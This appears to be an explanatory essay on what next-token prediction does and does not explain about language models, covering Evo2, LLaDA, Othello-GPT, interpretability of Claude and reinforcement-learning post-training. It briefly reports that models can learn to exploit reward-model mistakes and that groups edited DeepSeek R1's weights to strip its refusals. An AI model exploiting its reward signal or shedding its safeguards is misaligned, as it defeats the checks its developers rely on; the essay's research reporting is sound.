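Other researchers have attributed in-context learning to features of human language, such as the way its parts combine into larger structures. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether in-context learning requires human language. It used Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, which use only four letters.

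Breslow and colleagues compiled 100 rules for turning one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing the string or changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. Each prompt contained 1 to 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new string for the model to transform. For Evo2, two randomly chosen DNA letters stood for 0 and 1. For comparison, the researchers gave Qwen3 base models, which had trained on ordinary text, the same problems with two random digits in place of the letters.

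In both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families, the average score rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 and 40 billion weights got more than 40% of the answers right, and the largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion, got almost 35%. All three did better than a program that always gave the most common output among the examples, which didn't improve with more examples.

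The comparison doesn't show that Evo2 is better at in-context learning than Qwen3. When the rule was to copy the string unchanged, the largest Evo2 model scored 62.5% and the largest Qwen3 model 12.5%, but with only eight trials per rule, that is five correct answers against one. Breslow and colleagues note that Qwen3 models copy strings easily when the prompt uses arrows and line breaks to set out the examples. Evo2 may also have had an advantage because the prompts resembled its training data, which included long sequences of the same few letters. The researchers present the result only as proof that in-context learning exists in a model of DNA.

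That shows that in-context learning doesn't require human language. The result is compatible with Chan's, because burstiness and rare items aren't unique to language, and DNA is also full of repeated sequences. Breslow and colleagues didn't vary the DNA that Evo2 trained on, so they couldn't tell which features of the DNA matter. Evo2 isn't a pure Transformer, but it has some attention layers, so the study can't show whether a network could learn in context without them.

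### Equal loss, unequal abilities

The one-layer Transformer and the count table lack abilities that a deeper Transformer has, but they also have a higher loss on new text. One could therefore argue that the objective, together with how low the loss is, explains a model's abilities. In Du's experiments, models of different sizes had similar exam scores at the same loss, which seems to support this.

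Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested the idea by training networks to fill in one hidden token per sentence of artificial text. They had written the rules that generated the text, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train the networks until their loss was close to it. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representations to do a related task, such as identifying the grammatical category of part of a sentence.

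| Model | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network trained to do badly on later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

With unlimited data and a row for every possible context, a count table would become the table of exact probabilities. This table has the lowest loss but the worst results on both tasks. Ordinary networks must therefore have learned something useful for these tasks that the probabilities don't provide as directly.

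Liu and colleagues found two other ways to improve the results without much change in the loss. One was to keep training after the loss stopped falling. (Networks trained on modular addition can similarly start to solve new problems long after they fit their training examples.) The other was to use a larger network, which raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the type of text. They also mention that Xie and co-authors found larger models to be better at in-context learning than smaller ones with similar perplexity.

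Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient descent. Each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so the weights keep moving even when the loss is as low as it can go. They prove that, under certain conditions, this movement leads towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Flatter networks also did better on the later tasks. For a simple language of matching brackets, they prove that the flattest solution keeps count of the brackets, which is useful for other tasks, while other solutions with the lowest possible loss rely on random features that don't help with those tasks.

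These are differences in what a network can learn next, not in the text it produces. Two models that give the same probabilities in every possible context will behave the same way under the same decoding rule, even if they differ internally. But two models can have the same average loss and still give different probabilities. One may be better at predicting code and the other dialogue, or they may differ only on prompts unlike anything in the training distribution. Liu and colleagues used simplified text and networks with at most 730 million weights, so their experiments don't show how large these differences are in practice.

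Chance can also make a difference, as it did for Zhao's small networks, which differed only in their random seeds.

### Filling in masked text

The substitution test requires researchers to do the opposite, changing the objective and checking whether the abilities remain. Nie and colleagues did this with LLaDA, an 8-billion-weight model trained to fill in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which turns a fully masked text into a finished one over a series of steps.

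For each training text, a program picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability t. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from those that remain on both sides. The loss is

L = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)]

where the sum covers the hidden tokens and E is the average over texts, values of t and choices of which tokens to hide. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with a row of masks and predicts all the tokens at once. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, masks the others again and repeats the process.

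The table compares LLaDA's base model with the Llama 3 base model of the same size, which learned by next-token prediction.

| Test | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9% | 65.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7% | 53.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 74.4% | 80.6% |

Most of these tests included worked examples in the prompt, so LLaDA must be able to use them too. The two models trained on different texts, 2.3 trillion tokens for LLaDA and 15 trillion for Llama 3, which may explain some of the gaps in both directions. Nie and colleagues also trained smaller models of both kinds on the same data and found similar overall performance across six tasks. They didn't have enough computing power to repeat this comparison at LLaDA's full size.

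This seems to be weaker evidence than it looks that these abilities don't require next-token prediction, because the two objectives are more similar than they appear. The probability of "cats drink milk" is the probability of "cats", times that of "drink" after "cats", times that of "milk" after both. It is also the probability that the third word is "milk", times that of "cats" as the first word given "milk", times that of "drink" given the other two. A perfect model would get the same result in any order. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that LLaDA's type of loss equals the ordinary next-token loss averaged over random orders.

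This average is also an upper bound on the model's negative log-probability for the text, the ordinary measure of how well a model predicts it. Suppose an imperfect model gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 in one order and 0.02 in another. If the model picks one of these orders at random, it will produce the sentence with probability 0.26, whose negative logarithm is 1.35. The average of the two separate negative logarithms is 2.30. The second figure can never be lower than the first, so training that reduces LLaDA's loss also lowers the upper bound.

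Nie and colleagues conclude that learning the probability distribution of text is what matters, and that predicting tokens from left to right is only one way to learn it. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first, because it replaced one method of modelling text with another and so couldn't show what would happen without any such objective. A simple form of in-context learning did develop in Chan's networks, which only labelled images, but a network is much less likely to learn to program without modelling code in some way.

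### What predicting in order still contributes

Next-token prediction is not sufficient for writing code or for in-context learning, since a count table has the same objective and can do neither. Predicting tokens from left to right isn't necessary for these abilities either, at least at the level LLaDA reaches. But the order of prediction affects how much training a model needs and which tasks are difficult for it.

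Wang and colleagues compared about 1,700 models to measure how much computation training takes. At the largest amount of computation in this comparison, a diffusion model that worked on the whole text at once needed 17.8 times as much computation as a next-token model to reach the same loss. Some of this gap came from scoring the diffusion model on random orders that it wouldn't use in practice. When they scored it in the order it would use, the ratio fell to 12.8.

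Most large diffusion models now divide the text into blocks, produce the blocks from left to right, and fill in masks only within the current block. With the most efficient network design, this reduced the ratio to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. A block of one token would be next-token prediction, so the ratio fell as the objective came closer to predicting tokens in order. However, Wang and colleagues tested this on far smaller training runs than LLaDA's.

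The order also matters for the reversal curse. Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a well-known Chinese poem and asked for either the next line or the previous one. GPT-4o got 82.7% of the next lines right but only 34.3% of the previous ones, while LLaDA got 48.8% and 42.4%. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as breaking the reversal curse, but LLaDA's gap was smaller largely because it did much worse than GPT-4o on next lines. On previous lines, it was only about four points ahead of Qwen2.5, a next-token model of similar size.

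Another difference appears when a prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning, as some software does. A next-token model then has to choose the answer before writing any of the steps. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 lost up to 67% of its accuracy on sets of mathematics problems when the answer came first, while LLaDA lost no more than 14%. LLaDA can leave the answer masked while it fills in the reasoning below. It settled on an answer after about 10 of its 256 steps on problems that only required adding three numbers, but took about 203 steps on the hardest problems and still got nearly all of them wrong.

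The way a diffusion model writes doesn't fully explain this advantage. Yu and colleagues also tested Dream, a diffusion model whose developers started from the weights of a next-token model. Dream can also fill in tokens in any order, but it lost about 46% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems when it had to put the answer first. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream kept some dependence on order from its earlier training.

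## What has been found inside trained models

LLaDA and Llama 3 get similar scores on exam questions, but the scores don't show whether the two models find their answers in the same way. To learn how a network produces an output, researchers have to examine its weights and activations, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They usually look for a pattern in the activations that could be one step in producing the output, then alter that pattern and check whether the output changes as expected. They need to alter it because a network may contain information that has no effect on its output.

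### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete accounts of a trained model, a tiny one-layer Transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 is 17 instead of 130. The network received two numbers and an equals sign as tokens and had to predict the answer as the next token. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

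A table of answers would solve this task. So would adding normally and subtracting 113 when the total is too large. The trained network instead turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles. It does this at five different "key frequencies", which determine how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. At frequency 14, the sum 60 + 70 works like this:

1. Each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn, so 60 comes to 840/113 turns. Whole turns make no difference, which leaves 49/113 of a turn, or 156°. In the same way, 70 ends up at 76/113 of a turn, or 242°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
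2. The network combines the two angles using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Here that gives (−0.914 × −0.468) − (0.405 × −0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38°, or 12/113 of a turn. A similar identity gives the sine.
3. Each possible answer also has a position on the circle, and its score is the cosine of the angle between that position and the combined one. The number 17 is at 12/113 of a turn, so the angle is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.

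One frequency isn't enough to single out the correct answer, because the wrong answer 25 is at 11/113 of a turn and still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five frequencies. The table shows the result for three candidate answers, assuming for simplicity that each frequency has equal weight.

| Key frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
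| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the key frequencies from its output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change.

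### How the method formed during training

Before it learned this method, the network memorised the training sums and failed on others. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, long after it had fitted the training sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Once they understood the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did using only its five key frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training sums without them. Both measures changed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy on new sums jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers still had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

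The network changed methods in large part because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does, so weight decay favours it. The objective alone doesn't explain the change, because the network's loss on the training sums was already close to zero. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to solve new sums.

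Other training settings matter too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing them can lead a network to learn a different circuit for the same task. (A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out a computation.)

The way researchers analyse a network also affects what they find. Networks can learn modular multiplication as well, and earlier studies seemed to show that they use a messy method involving every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the method looked messy because it was analysed with a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo a prime number, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, so two such numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers analysed the network in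 terms of these exponents, they found a simple method that turns multiplication into addition.

### A game board that the training data never showed

Modular addition has few enough possible inputs for a network to memorise them all, but the board game Othello has far too many possible games for that. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

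In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer Transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games of Othello, written as lists of squares such as C5 or D6. They gave it no board, colours or rules. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a network on data that left out every game beginning with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it hadn't simply memorised whole games.

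To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input. The best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

They therefore changed the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its computation. If the network was using its representation of the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The researchers counted each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. Judged against the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as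 well on boards that no legal game could produce, which the network couldn't have remembered from its training games. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe to recover the board, because a simpler, linear one was wrong more than 20% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Li's team had been looking for the wrong categories. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. A linear probe using these categories was 99.6% accurate. Nanda's team could then change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

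Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general argument that a network can't acquire a model of the world from sequences of symbols alone. It has an internal state that represents the board and affects its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein wanted to know whether the octopus had this kind of state. But Othello has exact rules and a board of only 64 squares, so the result doesn't show how well a language model represents anything as complicated as a bear attack.

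### A bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because a game lasts up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to perform successive steps. Jennifer Lin and co-authors (2024) concluded that it had instead learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules of thumb.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of Lin's examples, a neuron that responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule covers only a small part of the board, and it can be wrong because it doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4.

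Singh and colleagues tried to describe every neuron with a short set of rules of this kind. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). The researchers then switched off the neurons that their rules linked to a particular pattern of discs. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern made legal fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.76% of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe, but the network can usually produce the same move in other ways.

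Nanda and co-authors found another sign that the network uses several methods together. In the second half of a game, it often identifies the legal moves before the layer where its representation of the board is complete. They suggest that it may use a shortcut, since empty squares are more likely to be legal moves late in the game. But changing the represented board in these positions still changed the network's predictions, so it was continuing to use that representation.

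Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the sense that it represents the board and uses that representation, but it doesn't seem to apply the rules in the general form that a rule book gives. This may be why it still makes mistakes that a short program wouldn't. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game to 7.1% at move 58.

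### Good predictions from an incoherent map

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes the Othello experiments as evidence that language models learn the rules of a complex system "rather than merely memorizing patterns". Whether a model learns the rules seems to depend on the games it was trained on. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games from real championships, and Vafa and co-authors later compared the two kinds of network.

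Different openings can lead to the same board, after which the same moves are legal. Cao and colleagues report that in Vafa's tests, the network trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones led it to produce mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games had the same objective but didn't have these problems.

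Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves and represent the board almost perfectly while probably relying on memorised patterns. The championship network in Li's study is a weak example, because its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the best probe misread 9.4% of squares. It had also trained on only about 112,000 games, so its problems may come from too little data as well as from the narrow range of moves that experts play.

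Vafa and co-authors described similar problems outside board games. One network gave good street directions even though its answers implied an incoherent map. Another predicted orbits well without having learned Newtonian mechanics. Kepler's laws also describe orbits accurately without mentioning forces, which makes the second result less surprising.

These cases count against Sutskever's claim that a model can't predict well without understanding the reality behind its data. A network can do well on common routes with a map that is wrong elsewhere. Few ordinary test questions will reveal the errors, but an unusual detour might. This is a better reason to doubt a model's abilities than the "just" argument, because it points to a specific fault that we can use to predict when the model will fail.

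### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Commercial language models are much harder to study than Othello-GPT, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues dealt with this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second network, called a replacement model, to imitate parts of the original. Its 30 million "features" are artificial neurons that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers traced how these features influence each other, then tested the results by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Claude itself.

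Researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the new line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude changed the earlier words to lead up to "habit". They added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the next line with the added word 70% of the time. In one poem, a line about a peaceful night became one about "a lone white rabbit". In the couplet about the carrot, changing the features at any token other than the line break had no effect.

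Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The replacement model may have failed to capture these features in the other poems, or Claude may not always choose a rhyme in advance.

Later studies of other models have had mixed results. *What's the Plan?* reports that steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations, could change the rhymes of many different models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three, probes could recover information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they replaced those activations with ones from another text, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on this information.

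The two results may be compatible. Steering can show that a model is able to use a signal if someone makes it strong enough, but that doesn't mean the model normally relies on it. Other models may not choose rhymes as Claude does, even though they also learned to predict the next token.

### Components with many uses

Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 shows how memorisation and computation can work together. One path estimates the size of the total. Another finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

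Claude uses the same feature for text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 is from 1995. The "6 plus 9" feature was active just before the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, Claude predicted 1998. A count table would need a separate entry for each journal and volume, whereas Claude can use one feature for school sums, references and tables of astronomical measurements.

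Some components also work across languages. Claude used largely the same features to complete sentences asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Claude gave a word meaning "small" in the language of each prompt. However, they had to make the "synonym" features six times as strong as they had been in the English prompt.

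*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how a language model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The prediction depends on how many characters the line already contains. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the line has 44, and the next word is "language". The word doesn't fit, so the next token should be a line break. Counting characters is difficult for a language model because it receives tokens, which vary in length, instead of individual characters.

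Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count as a position along a curve in the space of its activations. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve, much as different place cells in an animal's brain are active in different places. The network adds up the lengths of the tokens to find its position on the curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which helps the network calculate how much room is left on the line. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study of other models, found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

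### What the objective left open

The training objective explains why these mechanisms are useful, since predicting the right total, a legal move, a rhyme or a line break lowers the loss. But nobody worked out from the objective alone that a network would add by rotation or count characters along a curve. So these explanations fail the derivation test, although researchers can often see afterwards why a method would lower the loss.

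Rhyming also shows that next-token training can teach a network to prepare for later words, though the name "next-token prediction" can suggest otherwise. The training loss covers every position in a text, and later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones. When a network gives a low probability to a rhyme, gradient descent can therefore adjust what it computes at the line break as well as at the end of the line. However, Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task shows that a network doesn't always learn to prepare, even when doing so would lower the loss.

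Claude had also gone through post-training, so pretraining may not explain everything the researchers found in it. Othello-GPT is clearer evidence on this point because its developers trained it only to predict the next move.

The mechanisms found inside these networks include memorised patterns, such as a table of one-digit sums and hundreds of local rules about Othello. But a network can combine such parts to handle inputs it has never received.

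### Limits of looking inside

Researchers understand only a small part of what happens inside a large model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples are good evidence that Claude can choose a rhyme in advance, but they can't show how often it plans this way in ordinary writing.

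The replacement model adds further uncertainty. It doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, so the researchers add correction terms that they can't interpret. It also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. In the French version of the antonym task, a crucial step seems to depend on which tokens the attention heads attend to, so the method misses it. The features may also influence each other differently in Claude than in the replacement model. For this reason, the researchers rely most on experiments that change Claude's output.

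Researchers can check an explanation of a small network much more thoroughly, because they can compare it with nearly the whole computation. But Nanda and colleagues say that even their one-layer network, which could only add, took significant manual effort to understand. Keller and Eisenmann write in their survey that such methods are still far from explaining all the abilities of language models.

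A complete diagram of the influences among millions of features might not be much easier to use than the network itself. It would have the same problem as Putnam's particle-by-particle description of a peg. Lindsey and colleagues therefore remove the weaker connections and group related features by hand, producing what they call "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". People can understand these diagrams and use them to predict the effect of a change, but a diagram of how Claude answers one prompt may leave out something that matters for another prompt.

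## What further training changes

Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, nearly all models that companies offer in 2026 have gone through post-training, but people still call them next-token predictors. The phrase has two meanings, and post-training affects only one of them.

### Two meanings of "next-token predictor"

"Next-token prediction" can describe how a system produces text, one token at a time. This is as true of current chatbots as it was of GPT-3, except for diffusion models such as LLaDA. The phrase can also describe what developers optimised the system to do. In pretraining, they optimise it to match existing text, but that description is incomplete for a model that has also gone through reinforcement learning.

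*“Next-token predictor” is the wrong mental model for LLMs* (Downes, 2026) discusses a blog post in which Garrin McGoldrick illustrates the difference with two chess programs. The first predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The second picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning, and learned partly from games it generated by exploring on its own. Both output one move at a time, but McGoldrick thinks it "would be strange" to call the second a next-move predictor.

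The two programs choose different moves when the best move is one that experts wouldn't play. Lin gives an example from the board game Go. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a very effective move that observers would have thought extremely unlikely for a professional. A perfect predictor of professional play would hardly ever choose it. AlphaGo found the move because reinforcement learning had rewarded it for winning games against itself.

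Downes finds McGoldrick's argument convincing and thinks today's language models work like the second program. But most requests to a chatbot have no equivalent of winning. Lin notes that search guided by an evaluator works best when a program can check the results against explicit criteria, as in games and formal mathematics.

When developers fine-tune a model on examples of good assistant replies, they usually keep the next-token loss from pretraining and change only the text. Reinforcement learning, another form of post-training, changes the objective itself.

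### Rewards for whole answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, the answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward usually comes from human ratings or an automatic check, since there is no correct next token to compare with.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the method based on human ratings. People compare pairs of texts and say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. The raters can also disagree. In two studies the paper cites, they agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the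 time.

Automatic checks avoid the need for raters. A program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the main reason for the success of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

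GRPO, a common version of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose one answer in eight is right and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is then 0.125. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.33. The right answer gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

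Post-training can also teach a model what to avoid. Lin describes how R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refuses some political questions or gives official answers. Some of this behavior comes from filters in the company's app, but some is in the weights, which anyone can download. Other groups have fine-tuned or edited the weights to remove many of the refusals while keeping most of the model's reasoning ability. Refusals and reasoning were therefore partly separable, but not completely, because the original model could stop reasoning step by step when a longer problem contained a sensitive question.

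### What the base model contributes

A model trained only to maximise its reward has no incentive to keep its answers varied. If one answer has the highest reward, the best strategy is to give that answer a probability of 1. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite cases in translation, summarisation and storytelling where this kind of training made the output less fluent and more repetitive. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

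J = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers, and π is the distribution of the model in training. KL is the same divergence that measured the gap between a model's predictions and the true distribution of text. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. The distribution that maximises J is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they sum to one. Suppose a base model gives a correct answer with probability 0.01 and a wrong one with probability 0.99, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.2. The correct answer's weight is 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, and the wrong answer's is 0.99 × 1. The correct answer's probability after rescaling is 1.48/2.47, or about 0.60.

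The probability of the correct answer stops at 0.60 because of the penalty. At that point, the expected reward is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.42, which leaves 0.18. Always giving the correct answer would earn a reward of 1, but the penalty would rise to 0.92 and leave only 0.08. Leaving the base model unchanged would give 0.01.

The result depends heavily on how probable the correct answer was to begin with.

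| Probability in the base model | Best probability with β = 0.2 | Best probability with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The base model also affects which of several good answers the trained model gives. Suppose the probability of 0.01 covers two correct solutions, one with a base probability of 0.008 and the other 0.002. Both earn the same reward, so the formula keeps the base model's four-to-one ratio between them, and their probabilities after training are about 0.48 and 0.12.

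Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning is better understood as updating a prior than as maximising a reward. If so, some tendencies from pretraining should survive. This fits the finding that o1 still did better when the correct answer was probable text.

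In practice, the formula often restricts a model much less than this example suggests. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main comparison of training methods, and set β to 0.001 when they tested it. With that value, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of an answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. In theory, training could then make almost any answer the most likely one, however unlikely it was at first.

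The base model still matters in these cases because training can reward only the answers that the model writes. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.01, a group of eight attempts contains at least one about 8% of the time. If it has a probability of one in a million, almost no group contains one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that under GRPO, every attempt in a group with no correct answer gets a reward of 0, so none is better or worse than the average. The model therefore learns nothing from the problem, although hard problems like this are the ones that would require a new ability.

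### Whether training creates abilities or selects them

DeepSeek's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and the resulting model wrote long solutions, checking and correcting its work along the way. Many people concluded that this training lets a model develop new ways of reasoning for itself. Yue and colleagues tested whether base models could already solve the problems that models with this training solved.

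Pass@k is the share of problems for which a model gets at least one right answer in k attempts. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate for single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

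Further training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem while lowering its score with many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model scores 5% with one attempt and almost 100% with 128. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its score is now 45% with one attempt, but only 50% with 128.

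A model that makes hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by accident. To check for this, the researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. For two competition problems, they measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these were among the kinds of solution the base model already tended to write.

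Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". There is good support for "originate from", but "bounded by" is too strong, because a model that has failed a problem 256 times might solve it on the next attempt. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing every attempt in a test of that length. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) therefore treats the crossover as a sign of how training moves probability between problems, not as an absolute limit on what a base model can do.

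Later studies mostly agree that short training runs select among answers the base model can already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems a base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it hadn't solved, so the problems the trained model solved weren't simply a subset of those the base model solved. Some of these gains and losses may be luck, because a problem that a model solves only occasionally can count as solved in one test and unsolved in the next.

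### The word "Okay"

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, to begin each answer with the same two tokens. The first was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was the word "Okay". This raised the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 42% to 78% without changing any weights. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

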